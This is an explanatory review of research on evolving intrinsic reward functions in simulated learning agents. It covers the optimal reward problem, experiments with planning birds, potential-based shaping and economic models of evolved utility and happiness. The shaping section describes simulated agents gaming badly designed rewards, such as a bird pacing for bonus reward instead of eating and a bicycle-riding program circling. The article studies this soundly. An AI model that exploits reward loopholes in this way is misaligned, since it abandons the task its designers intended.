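# Evolving intrinsic reward functions in simulated agents as a model of how valence arises

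## Fitness, reward and valence in agents that learn

In some computer simulations, an agent learns from a reward signal that it computes internally, while a slower process modelled on natural selection determines the rule for computing that signal. This process compares agents by their fitness, a separate score such as the amount of food they eat over a lifetime or the number of offspring they leave. Researchers have run such simulations since the early 1990s. In several of them, the rule that produces the highest fitness also rewards or punishes events that do not count towards fitness.

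Valence is how good or bad a state is for the one who is in it, as in pleasure and pain. Natural selection presumably did much to determine which states feel good to which animals. Researchers cannot rerun that history, but they can simulate a much simplified version of it thousands of times and inspect every quantity.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to increase a numerical signal. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) gives a typical small example, a simulated bird that hunts worms on a grid of nine squares. Each of the grid's three rows is a dead-end corridor, and a worm lies at the far end of one of them. Once the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another corridor. To make the basic terms easier to see, suppose instead that the worm always comes back in the same place.

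At each moment the bird is in some *state*, which consists of the square it occupies, whether it is hungry, and whether there is a worm underfoot. It picks an *action*, either moving one square in any of four directions or eating. Its *policy* is the rule that links states to actions, and learning means changing the policy. After each step the bird gets a *reward*, which is a single number, say 1 for eating a worm and 0 for anything else. It aims to maximize its total future reward, usually with a *discount* that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the figure Singh and colleagues use, a worm ten steps away counts for about 0.90 of a worm now, and a worm a hundred steps away for about 0.37.

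Most steps bring no reward, including the step that matters most, turning into the right corridor. Many learning methods deal with this by building a *value function*, an estimate of the reward that will follow from each state. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

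Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions b available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the old estimate. Suppose all estimates start at zero and α is 0.5. The first worm raises the estimate for eating on that square to 0.5. The next time the bird steps onto the square and finds a worm, the estimate for the step rises to about 0.25, because the step brings no reward itself but leads to a state with an estimated value of 0.5. After enough trips, the estimate for turning in at the mouth of the corridor also rises, and the bird turns in even though turning has never been directly rewarded.

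An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never find a better action, so simple learners also act at random on a small fraction of steps. More elaborate agents, such as the bird in the original experiment, learn a model of their world and use it to plan.

### The critic inside the animal

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows an agent that sends actions to an environment and gets back states and rewards. The rewards come from a "critic" in the environment that scores the agent's actions. This is accurate enough for a program that plays a game, because a programmer defined the score, but it is misleading for an animal, whose environment doesn't score its actions.

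Singh and colleagues therefore redrew the diagram, adapting a version from 2004, and split the environment in two. The external environment contains the worms and walls. The internal environment contains everything inside the animal except the part that learns, so it includes the critic and the muscles. The learning part makes decisions, and the muscles turn them into movements. In this diagram, the "agent" of reinforcement learning is only part of the animal. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as the component of an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning.

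A worm is rewarding to a bird only because the bird's critic combines the worm's taste with the current state of the bird's stomach to produce a reward signal. Following the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, Barto distinguishes a reward, which is an object or event, from a reward signal, which neurons produce. Even animals with no unmet needs will work hard for electrical stimulation of certain brain areas, which seems to supply the signal without any useful object.

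The rule that the critic applies is the *reward function*. An animal inherits this function, so selection can change it, and the simulations make use of that fact.

### Nutrition, sweetness and the shop on the corner

Fitness, reward and value are easily confused, but the taste for sugar shows how they differ. Sugar increased our ancestors' fitness because it supplied energy, which they often ran short of, and so helped them to survive and leave offspring. An infant's liking for sweet things comes from the reward function and requires no knowledge of energy. The same child later discovers that a particular shop sells good pastries, and begins to look forward to the street where it stands. The liking for the shop belongs to the value function, which the child built from experience.

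A calorie-free sweetener triggers the reward signal but provides almost no nutrition. If a pastry shop changes owners and its pastries turn stale, a regular customer's liking for the shop fades within weeks, but the liking for sweetness stays. Bad experiences also combine evolved and learned responses. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, gives the example of someone who wakes up vomiting after a chicken salad and for weeks afterwards cannot bear the thought of chicken. Natural selection made nausea unpleasant, but the person learned the aversion to chicken in a single night.

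Psychologists call the inherited kind of reward *primary* and the learned kind *secondary*. This distinction was important in a dispute about curiosity. In the 1940s Clark Hull held that all motivation comes either from a few bodily drives, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, or from things an animal has learned to associate with relieving them. On this view, exploration is pleasant only because it has led to food or safety before. Several findings count against this. Under some conditions hungry rats explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new. Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles that earned them nothing. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned much about where it leads. The chance to explore also remains rewarding when no primary reward follows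 it, whereas a secondary reward gradually stops being rewarding under the same conditions.

Singh and colleagues conclude from these findings that evolution built in the reward for exploring. That seems right, at least for the cases listed. But the animal evidence cannot show which features of an animal or its surroundings made such a reward useful, because nobody can remove one feature and rerun evolution.

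Rewards of this sort are usually called *intrinsic*, a word with several meanings. Psychologists apply it to activities that people or animals pursue for their own sake. For the simulations, it is more useful to define an intrinsic reward as a reward for an event that does not itself add to fitness. Defining it as a reward that comes from inside would not narrow the term, because every reward signal does. A *fitness-based reward* function, by contrast, rewards exactly what counts as fitness. In nature the difference is one of degree. As Singh and colleagues point out, sex is closer to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it. In a simulation the distinction is sharp, because the experimenter defines fitness.

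### Valence

Pain, thirst, grief, joy and cheerfulness have little in common except that each is good or bad to experience. Carruthers takes valence to be this shared component and describes three functions it has. When a person imagines several courses of action, they generally choose the one with the best overall valence, unless it conflicts with a goal they already have. When an outcome is better or worse than expected, the difference raises or lowers the value the person attaches to outcomes of that type. Valence also draws attention to whatever has it, so a half-noticed word can set off a daydream about a holiday.

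The first two jobs look much like what reward and value do in a reinforcement learner, but the match is loose. Reward is one number that can be positive or negative, whereas largely separate brain networks handle positive and negative valence. Carruthers therefore prefers to speak of a common scale on which an animal can compare the two. It is also unclear which quantity in the agent should count as valence. The reward signal is the obvious candidate, but looking forward to a pastry is also pleasant, and such anticipation resembles learned value. In *Painful intelligence*, Hyvärinen (2022) assumes that suffering comes mainly from frustration, the failure to get a reward that the agent wanted or expected. On that assumption, much of the badness would lie in the gap between expectation and result.

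All of this concerns the functional role of valence, meaning its effects on choice, learning and attention, rather than its felt character, such as what it is like to be in pain. Barto says that the standard theory of reinforcement learning contains no "feeling" of pleasantness or unpleasantness, and that a framework based on maximising a quantity does not need one. Carruthers argues that valence need not be conscious even in people, since the valence of an unconscious memory can bring the memory to mind. If that is right, one can study how selection shapes the functional role without first deciding whether the agent feels, or could feel, anything. *We (Still!) Need to Talk About Valence* (2023) argues that affective scientists often leave the term ill-defined, and draws on an informal survey of researchers to show how they disagree.

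### Why reward anything but offspring?

Natural selection acts on reproduction, yet animals spend their time seeking food, warmth and company. Barto quotes the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who asked why people "have utility for anything else" given that evolution selects for leaving descendants.

Food is rewarding partly because offspring arrive late and seldom, so a young animal rewarded only for births would have nothing to learn from while it starved. This delay does not explain why rewarding more than eating can help when the experimenter defines fitness as food eaten, since a reward for eating is then already based on fitness and can arrive many times in a life. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes a simulated world of this type, in which drinking adds nothing to fitness but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The agent could in principle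 have learned the importance of water from its effect on eating, but it did better with a reward function that penalised thirst from the start, and the best one found did so.

Experiments like this one have two loops. In the *inner loop*, an agent starts life with a given reward function and no useful value estimates, learns throughout its life, and ends with a fitness score. In the *outer loop*, some process compares the scores and changes the reward function for later agents. This process may be simulated evolution, a search through every candidate on a list, or a method that calculates which small change would help. Because one life can go well by luck, the experimenter usually averages fitness over many lives in differing environments. The learned values are lost when the agent dies, and only the reward function carries over. Barto, Singh and Lewis hypothesise in *Intrinsically Motivated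 Machines* that the reward function should capture what stays the same across environments, and the value function what is particular to one. For example, if every environment has food and water but in different corners, an agent can inherit a penalty for thirst but has to learn the way to the water. The *optimal reward problem* is to find the reward function that gives a particular agent the highest expected fitness.

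Learning can also affect what a population inherits through the *Baldwin effect*, in which behaviour that individuals first had to learn becomes inborn over generations, although no one inherits what its parents learned. *Sinking In* (Heyes, Chater and Dwyer, 2020) illustrates this with squirrels driven into a region where the only food is a hard nut. Some learn by luck and persistence to bite and hammer it open, and they survive. Selection then favours any mutation that makes the trick quicker to learn, until squirrels perform it with little or no practice. Well-documented cases are few, and the best one in the paper comes from fruit flies. Researchers let the flies learn that one fruit flavour came with bitter quinine, then bred only from eggs laid on the other flavour. After 45 generations the flies linked flavours with quinine faster than their ancestors had, including flavours new to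 the experiment, while control lines bred without quinine did not change. The flies inherited quicker learning but still had to find out which flavour to avoid, so the experiment shows the early part of the process better than its end point.

The Baldwin effect complicates the puzzle about reward. If selection can build in the behaviour itself, an inherited reward that leads each generation to relearn it may be only a temporary aid, or may never be needed. The question is then when selection produces a reward function that differs from fitness, and when it keeps one. Economists and biologists have studied this with mathematical models. Others have searched every reward function in a small world, or bred *evaluation networks*, inherited neural networks that score situations to provide the learning signal. More recent experiments use calculus to adjust the reward function, and some let populations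 evolve with no internal reward.

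## The optimal reward problem

Whether selection favours a reward function that differs from fitness depends on the animal that has to learn from it and on the world the animal lives in. Singh and colleagues state the optimal reward problem formally in a way that leaves both open. They hold the agent's senses, its memory and its way of learning fixed, vary only the reward function, and write the best one as

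r_opt = arg max over r in R of E[ F(h) ], where M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩

M is an environment, and P is the probability distribution over environments. A is the agent, A(r) is the agent with reward function r, and ⟨A(r), M⟩ is its life in M. Each life produces a history h, the full sequence of what the agent observed and did. The sign ∼ means "drawn at random from", since the same agent can have different histories in the same environment if chance plays a part. F turns a history into one number, its fitness, such as the count of worms eaten. E is the average over all environments and histories, weighted by their probability. R is the set of reward functions the agent could have, and "arg max" picks the member of R for which that average is highest.

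F does not include the agent's discounting, so each worm eaten adds a full unit, however far off it was when the bird made its plans. In the engineering version of the problem, a designer replaces evolution and the designer's score replaces fitness.

Singh and colleagues require R to contain the fitness-based reward function. Call it r_fit, and write V(r) for the expected fitness of the agent with reward function r. Then

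V(r_opt) ≥ V(r_fit)

because the highest value in a set cannot be lower than the value of one of its members. That is the whole proof, and it uses no facts about learning or about worms. For the same reason it settles very little. If r_fit is itself the best member of R, the two sides are equal and selection has no reason to depart from it. Singh and colleagues write that the agent with the optimal reward "will by definition outperform (in general, and never do worse than)" the other one, but only the "never do worse" follows from the definition. Whether some reward does strictly better is a question about particular agents in particular worlds.

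The assumption that R contains r_fit is harmless in a simulation, where the experimenter can give the agent a signal for each worm. It is doubtful for animals, because an animal that dies before its grandchildren are born cannot compute a signal that counts them. Selection may therefore be limited to a proxy, however intelligent the animal is. This difficulty does not arise in the experiments in this section, where r_fit is always available and the question is whether another reward can outperform it.

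### A nut tree three steps away

In an invented example, a bird lives for 12 steps. It starts at a patch of berries, which give 1 unit of fitness for each step it spends eating. A nut tree three steps away gives 4 units per step, and there is nothing to eat on the way. The bird does best by walking straight to the tree and eating nuts for the remaining nine steps, which gives a fitness of 36.

Suppose the bird knows how its world works but can plan only two steps ahead. At every step it compares all two-step plans, takes the first action of the best one, and then plans again. With the fitness-based reward, eating berries twice earns 2 and walking two steps earns nothing, so it stays. The comparison comes out the same at every later step, and the bird ends its life with 12.

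If the bird also receives a reward of 1.5 for each step towards the tree, two steps earn 3 while two berries still earn 2, so it sets off. Once it gets there, eating nuts twice earns 8, so it stays and ends with a fitness of 36. Its fitness has tripled, although walking adds nothing to fitness and the bird is as short-sighted as before.

A bird that plans five steps ahead goes to the nuts with the fitness-based reward alone, because walking for three steps and eating nuts for two earns 8, while eating berries for all five earns 5. (For a bird that plans four steps ahead, the two plans tie at 4.) The five-step bird reaches 36, the maximum possible in this world, so no other reward can improve on the fitness-based one.

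The best reward function also depends on the distribution P. Suppose the tree is barren in a proportion p of lives. The short-sighted bird can't take this into account when it sets off, because the tree is beyond its planning horizon. It walks to the barren tree and never returns to the berries, because stepping away and back still earns a reward of 1.5, while standing still earns nothing. Its average fitness is 36(1 − p), which exceeds the reliable 12 from berries only if p is below two thirds. If p is higher than that, the bird does better with r_fit.

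### Why limits leave room for other rewards

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that the contrast between the two birds is general. Seen from outside, any agent is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every possible history. Changing the reward changes which rule the agent follows, but the new rule still belongs to the set of all possible rules. An agent without limits that maximises fitness already follows the best rule in that set, so no other reward can make it do better. They offered this as a conjecture. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, states it outright, reasoning that the unlimited agent is already optimal for fitness.

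An unlimited agent plans to the end of its life, remembers everything that could matter, and accounts perfectly for what it doesn't know, so it explores exactly as much as is worthwhile. It would work out for itself that a thirsty animal needs water, or that nuts are worth walking to. No animal or machine can do this except in very small worlds, and agents that fall short of it are called *bounded*.

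A bounded agent with the fitness-based reward does not necessarily follow the fittest rule within its reach. With a different reward it follows a different rule, which can have higher fitness even though, as Sorg remarks, an agent that is bad at maximising fitness will generally be bad at maximising other quantities too. In the nut tree example, a reward for walking arrives within two steps, so a two-step planner can maximise it, and in that world maximising it happens to lead to the nuts.

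Sorg and colleagues therefore claim that for many kinds of limit, in many environments, some other reward works better than the fitness-based one, and that the kind of limit determines which reward does. Economists had reached a similar view of human wants by modeling people who understand the world imperfectly. No theorem shows that there are many such cases, so the claim rests on experiments.

### Birds that plan badly

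Four of the five experiments in the 2010 paper use a bird on a grid. The first takes place in the three corridors described earlier, with a worm that changes corridor after every meal but is always in view. The bird learns a model of its world by counting what follows each action, and uses the model to plan a fixed number of steps ahead, from 0 to 9. Eight steps are enough to reach a worm from anywhere. With fewer, the bird can't plan a route to the worm from some squares. Under the fitness-based reward, it expects no reward from any plan there, so it moves at random.

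Sorg and colleagues built the reward function from two weighted terms. The first is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The second is a novelty bonus, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The bonus is 0 for an action last taken one step ago and rises to 0.9 for one last taken ten steps ago. For each planning depth, they searched for the weights that led the bird to eat the most worms over 10,000 steps, then tested those weights in 200 trials of 200,000 steps each.

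At depth 0 the bird acts at random whatever its reward is, so no change to the reward helped. At depth 8 and above, the fitness-based reward was already optimal. In between, the novelty bonus helped a great deal, and at some depths it helped at least as much as two further steps of planning. Agents of middling ability seem likely to gain most in other settings too, since an agent needs some competence to benefit from a better reward.

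In the second experiment the bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it saw the worm only when it stood on the same square. Its model used only its current observation, so it could not take into account that it had just found a corridor empty. After it had eaten once at the end of a corridor, it kept predicting a fair chance of food there. With the fitness-based reward it kept trying the same place, and ate fewer than two worms on average in 200,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 1,200. With the best weights found, 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty, the bird with the faulty model ate about 14,900. Singh and colleagues report the same contrast over lives of 10,000 steps, with 409 worms for the best reward, 61 for random movement and 1 for the fitness-based reward.

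Novelty carries almost seven times the weight of eating because the bonus has to overcome the model's false predictions of food. The bonus also has to last, because the worm keeps moving and the bird has to keep searching all its life. In most applications of reinforcement learning, exploration ends once the agent knows its way around. A bird that could remember which corridors it had checked since its last meal ate about 23,000 worms, so the reward made up for much but not all of the missing memory.

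The third experiment put a dark room in the middle of the grid, covering two squares that the bird cannot tell apart when it is inside. Worms appear in the top-right and bottom-right corners, so the short route between them goes through the room. With the fitness-based reward, the bird repeatedly entered the room and came out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. Sorg and colleagues then let the reward function depend on how wrong the bird's recent predictions had been in each situation. One move in ten fails everywhere on the grid, but these failures add little to this measure because the resulting errors cancel out over time, whereas a wrong model keeps erring in the same direction.

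The best reward function found had a weight of 0.267 for eating and −0.963 for being in places where the bird's predictions fail. It also gave a small bonus, 0.047, for actions the bird had rarely tried. A newborn bird predicts badly everywhere, so without this bonus the penalty might keep it from ever going out to learn. With these weights, the bird took the long way around the dark room. Sorg likens the penalty to anxiety. Nothing in the dark room harms the bird, and a bird with a better memory would probably walk straight through, so the penalty makes sense only for an agent that handles dark rooms poorly.

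The fourth experiment replaced the dark room with a fan that blows the bird away from the worm. In the bird's model, where the bird lands does not depend on where the worm is, which is false on the square with the fan. With the fitness-based reward, the bird tried to push through, although walking round was quicker. The table gives the worms eaten per step in the three worlds with faulty models.

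| World | Random movement | Fitness-based reward | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 (remembers where it has looked) |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 (best route round the room) |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 (best route round the fan) |

The weights found for the dark room also worked in the world with the fan (0.0782), and the weights found for the fan world worked in the dark room (0.0896). Weights rounded to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 did well in both. This is some evidence that one inherited reward function can work for an animal in worlds it has not encountered, though the same researchers built both worlds around the same kind of failure.

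The fifth was an existing standard test problem called the acrobot, in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. A Q-learning program divided the arm's possible positions and speeds into coarse bins, and was scored on the time it needed for 50 successful swings. Rewarding the height of the tip shortened this time at every bin size except the largest, and in many cases helped more than using finer bins.

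In all five cases the researchers knew what the agent was bad at and chose the reward's components accordingly, so the search only set their weights. The results show that better rewards than the fitness-based one exist for these agents, but not that evolution would produce a measure of novelty or of unreliable prediction. An animal would also need some machinery to compute such a measure. Sorg acknowledges that the thesis doesn't account for the resources needed to find a good reward function or to compute it.

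### Too little time to learn

A short life also limits an agent. In an experiment in Sorg's thesis, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with an endless supply of worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm adds 0.04 to fitness and eating a fish adds 1. To get a fish, the agent has to pick up a worm and carry it past several barriers without eating it. The agent uses Q-learning, acts at random on one step in ten, and needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Sorg varied the agent's lifespan from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and, for each lifespan, searched for the best rewards for eating a worm, eating a fish and eating nothing.

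For lives shorter than 12,000 steps, the best reward function gave a small reward for eating worms and none for eating fish. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, an agent could learn to fish but had no time to benefit from it, so the best function rewarded worms highly and punished fish heavily, even though fish contributed more to fitness. From 26,000 steps on, it rewarded fish and punished worms, which kept the agent from eating the worms it was carrying as bait.

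An agent with a fitness-based reward took up fishing only in lives of about 40,000 steps or more, even though Sorg had searched for the best constant to add to all its rewards. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of worms and fish, but it affects how the agent explores at the start. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 0.01 to every reward raises the total value of an endless life by 1, so if the agent's estimates all start at zero, they start too low.

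In the boxes experiment of Singh and colleagues, the best reward function also rewards events that don't themselves contribute to fitness. For the fishing agent, the best function in long lives even punishes an event that does contribute. The result also depends on details of the agent. When Sorg made it act at random more often, it had more trouble carrying a worm all the way to the fish, and the switch from worms to fish came only in longer lives.

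### Rewards for progress, and how they go wrong

In the nut tree world, any reward between 1 and 8 for a step towards the tree would have worked as well as 1.5. Suppose the reward is 9 instead. The two-step bird still walks to the tree. Once there, it can get 8 by eating nuts twice or 9 by stepping away and back, so it steps away. It then plans to return and eat, for a total of 9 + 4 = 13, but when it arrives it plans again and steps away for the same reason as before. If it always looks two steps ahead, even when its life is about to end, it never eats and its fitness is 0.

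Pacing earns 4.5 per step on average and eating earns 4, so even a bird that planned its whole life would pace, and would eat a single nut at the very end. The bird paces this time because the reward has changed which behaviour is best, not because the bird is short-sighted. Randløv and Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998, when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Sorg recounts that they added a small reward for travelling in the right direction but no penalty for travelling in the wrong one, and the program rode in circles.

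With a penalty of 9 for each step away from the tree, stepping away and back earns nothing and eating nuts twice earns 8, so the bird stays and ends with 36. The size of the reward then matters much less. Any reward above 1 per step gets the two-step bird moving, and no reward is too high, because the penalty cancels it on every round trip.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this idea into a general rule in 1999, which they called *potential-based shaping*. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, summarises it. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and on each move from s to s′ add to the ordinary reward the bonus

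B(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. For the bird, take γ = 1 and let Φ be 0 at the berries, 9 and 18 on the way, and 27 at the tree. A step towards the tree then earns 9 and a step back costs 9. The potential works like height on a hillside. The bird earns a bonus for climbing and repays it on the way down, so no loop brings a profit.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that under standard conditions a policy that is optimal with such a bonus is also optimal without it. The reason is that the bonuses along any path mostly cancel. After H steps their discounted sum is

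γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0)

where s_0 is the first state and s_H the last. In an endless life with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to nothing. What remains is −Φ(s_0), which is the same for every policy and so cannot change which one is best.

In a life with a fixed end, the leftover term can change which behavior earns the most reward. If the bird lived for only three steps, walking to the tree would earn 27 and eating berries would earn 3, so a bird that planned all three steps would walk to the tree and die without having eaten. To keep the guarantee, Φ has to be the same at every state in which a life can end.

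Conversely, any extra reward that does not have this form will change which behavior is best in some world, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). One example is the reward of 1.5 with no penalty for stepping back. It does no harm while nuts are worth 4, but if the berries disappeared and nuts were worth only 0.5, even a far-sighted bird would pace back and forth, earning an average of 0.75 per step.

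All this concerns the best policy, which a bounded agent may not find. Suppose the potential falls by 2 with each step towards the tree. A bird that plans its whole life still goes, because 36 − 6 is more than 12. The five-step planner, which needed no help before, now expects 8 − 6 = 2 from walking and 5 from berries, so it stays. A bad potential can therefore do lasting damage to a bounded agent, though a good potential can also help.

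### What shaping cannot repair

Wiewiora proved that a Q-learning agent with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one without the bonus that starts with Φ(s) added to its value estimates, provided both have the same experiences. If they choose actions by comparing estimates, as nearly all such agents do, they also behave identically. Here, the apparent inborn reward is equivalent to an inborn expectation, which experience gradually corrects.

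Singh and colleagues conclude that shaping is a poor account of intrinsic reward in animals, because the appeal of exploring or playing does not wear off in this way. They add that shaping cannot make up for lasting limits. For example, the bird that could not see the worm computed the best plan according to its model, and the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell applies inside a mistaken model just as it does in the real world. With a potential-based bonus, the bird would compute the same useless plan. The novelty bonus worked because it changed which plan was best.

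Shaping is enough, however, for a planner whose only limit is depth. Sorg shows that a potential-based bonus has the same effect on such a planner as an estimate of the value of the state where each plan ends. Chess programs have long used such estimates. If the estimate is accurate, it accounts for everything beyond the planner's depth, and no other reward can do better.

Many planners also cannot examine every possible future and rely on a random sample, so errors arise all along a plan as well as at its end. A potential-based bonus has to treat two routes between the same states alike, while an unrestricted reward can favour the route on which the planner makes fewer mistakes. Sorg tuned both kinds of reward by a gradient method and compared them on small mazes with pits and on the board game Othello. In the mazes, the unrestricted rewards did better at every planning depth shown. In Othello,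 they did better when the program searched 16 moves ahead. They had no advantage at 2 moves, where errors have little room to build up, and no clear one at 32, perhaps because the errors had become too large for either kind to correct.

If the reward function is flexible enough, an outer loop can produce any behaviour. In Sorg's construction, the designer chooses a policy, then rewards the action it prescribes with 0 and every other action with −1. Any agent that looks at least one step ahead will follow the policy exactly. Such a reward function amounts to an instinct and leaves the agent nothing to learn. At the opposite extreme, a reward given only for reaching a goal leaves the agent to find the whole route. Sorg argues that the less limited an agent is, the better it does with rewards near the goal-only extreme.

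This bears on the question, raised by the Baldwin effect, of why selection would build in a reward rather than the behaviour itself. A bird with an inborn habit of walking three steps east finds the nut tree only if the tree is three steps east. If the bird instead has a reward for getting closer to nut trees, it can find one in any direction, but only if it can tell which way the tree lies and has time to plan or learn how to reach it.

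## Mathematical models of evolved preferences and happiness

Sorg's claim that limited agents often do better with a reward other than fitness rests on experiments. Economists have proved related claims in models simple enough to solve on paper. They describe preferences with a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. In the models below, the agent inherits this function and acts to increase its value, so it serves as a reward function. Most of these agents form beliefs about their options and choose once or twice, rather than learning by trial and error. The economist then works out which inherited utility function leads to the highest fitness.

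### Too few offspring to learn from

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studies an agent that learns. It faces a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, in which it repeatedly chooses between options without knowing how much food each one tends to yield. The amount of food it gets determines how quickly it has offspring on average. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, points out that one individual has too few offspring to judge its options by the offspring that follow.

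Suppose an animal spends 100 days at each of two feeding sites. Food from the first site leads to 2 offspring on average, and food from the second leads to 3. If births come at random, the worse site produces more offspring about a quarter of the time, and the sites tie about one time in six. An animal that counted offspring would therefore often choose the worse site, but one that measured food would have 100 daily measurements from each site to compare.

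Robson's solution is to give each amount of food a utility equal to the average rate at which it produces offspring. Selection can tune this conversion over many generations, so an individual only has to learn how much food its own options yield. Robson proved that an agent with this utility function and a simple rule of thumb, which requires no beliefs about probabilities, reaches the highest possible fitness whatever its options yield. Conversely, an agent whose rule achieves this for all possible yields must choose as if it had this utility function. The argument assumes that the agent makes a long series of choices and that the relationship between food and offspring stays constant while the yields vary.

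Robson cites an experiment in which great tits chose between two options with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early on to gain information and came within 5% of the highest achievable payoff. A utility function also reduces the number of instructions an animal must inherit. With 100 foods, an animal can make every choice using 100 ratings instead of a separate preference for each of the 4,950 pairs.

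Robson's function ranks amounts of food by expected offspring, so it explains why eating is rewarding in itself, but not why a reward would favour a less fit option over a fitter one. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson ignores relevant ideas from other evolutionary theory, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

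### A taste that corrects mistakes

An animal may also misjudge the consequences of its actions. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) models an agent that can take or leave an opportunity, such as food. If it eats, it survives to breed with probability p, and if it doesn't, with probability q. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next, and the agent estimates each from a noisy signal.

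The crucial assumption is that the animal must use the same rule for every signal, even though some signals are more reliable than others. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that this is unrealistic taken literally, but argue that any animal's judgement is coarse compared with the variety of situations it meets. Selection can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, but it would need far more trial and error to build in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body.

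The agent gets a utility of 1 for surviving to breed, 0 for failing, and y for the act of eating. If y is zero, it cares only about the outcome. Write δ for its estimate of p minus its estimate of q. It eats whenever y + δ is above zero, and the fittest y satisfies

E[ p − q | δ = −y ] = 0

The left side is the true average advantage of eating when the agent is exactly undecided. If this average were positive, a slightly stronger taste for food would raise survival by turning undecided occasions into meals. If it were negative, a weaker taste would help. The strength of the taste can therefore be optimal only if the average is zero. The proof also assumes that the true advantage of eating does not, on average, fall as the agent's estimate of it rises.

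An agent that reads its signals correctly needs no taste for food, because when it estimates that options are equally good, they are equally good on average. It still makes mistakes when its signals are misleading, but no taste could reduce those mistakes. Samuelson and Swinkels thus prove, for one kind of choice, what Sorg argued about unlimited agents in general. They also show that when an agent reads its signals imperfectly, the best y is almost never exactly zero.

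In one of their examples, the agent knows p exactly, and p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The true q is always one third, but the agent's estimate of it is pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the two estimates tie, p is one half on average, so eating would raise the chance of survival by one sixth. The best taste is y = 1/3. These assumptions imply that the agent survives 50% of the time without this taste and 52.5% of the time with it. If it knew q, it would survive 55.6% of the time, so the taste gives a little under half the benefit of knowing q.

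Because the formula refers only to occasions when the agent is undecided, a taste need not match the average value of its object. An agent that overrates food on average can still do better with an extra liking for it, if it overrates food mostly when the food looks excellent and it would have eaten anyway. When an agent's information is almost worthless, the best urge is nearly irresistible. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds. An act needs no utility of its own if the agent understands its consequences. For example, an animal that likes sex and knows how courtship leads to it need not enjoy courting.

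By the same reasoning, evolution can make an unchosen option unpleasant. Suppose a hunter judges the dangers of a hunt fairly well but misjudges the risk of famine. A strong liking for steak would send him on hunts he rightly thinks are too dangerous, while a weak liking would let him refuse a steak already in front of him. He does better with a moderate liking and a displeasure at leaving a visible steak uneaten, because the displeasure makes him eat available food without sending him out to hunt. This would explain why people who want to keep their appetite put the cashews back in the cupboard.

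In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a later draft, Rayo and Robson (2012) again ask why utility doesn't depend only on offspring. In their answer, the utility of food is inherited, while beliefs about where to find it belong to the individual. This resembles the division between reward and value that Barto, Singh and Lewis proposed.

### Happiness as a measuring instrument

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a tool for ranking actions. They ask which happiness function ranks them best, which includes how much pleasure a given amount of food should bring. In the 2005 draft, they describe a forager who sees where fruit and dangers are, chooses what to do, and collects an amount of fruit that depends partly on luck. Her happiness depends only on that amount, and she picks the action with the highest expected happiness. If she could compare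 expectations perfectly, any happiness function that rises with fruit would work.

The agent has two limits. Her happiness has a floor and a ceiling, which can be set at 0 and 1. She also can't distinguish between two actions whose expected happiness differs by less than a small threshold, so she picks between them at random. Each limit would be harmless without the other. With no floor or ceiling, selection could magnify differences in happiness until all of them were noticeable, and with perfect discrimination, even tiny differences would guide her choices. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) cites some evidence for the bounds, which is that neurons in the brain's pleasure centres fire faster as electrical stimulation increases, but only up to a point.

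Suppose a forager chooses between a tree that yields 20 fruits on average and one that yields 19, and each harvest varies normally around its average with a standard deviation of 2. Her happiness can range only from 0 to 1, and she notices only differences of more than 0.05 in expected happiness. If happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for a hundred, the trees differ by 0.01 and she picks at random. Suppose instead that happiness is 0 below 19.5 fruits and 1 above. Her expected happiness is then her chance of getting more than 19.5 fruits, which is 0.60 at the better tree and 0.40 at the worse one, so she can tell them apart. A well-placed step reduces the most her choice can fall short of the best tree's average yield from five fruits to about a quarter of a fruit.

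Rayo and Becker prove that a single step is the best possible shape. The difference in expected happiness between two actions is

∫ V(y) [ f₁(y) − f₂(y) ] dy

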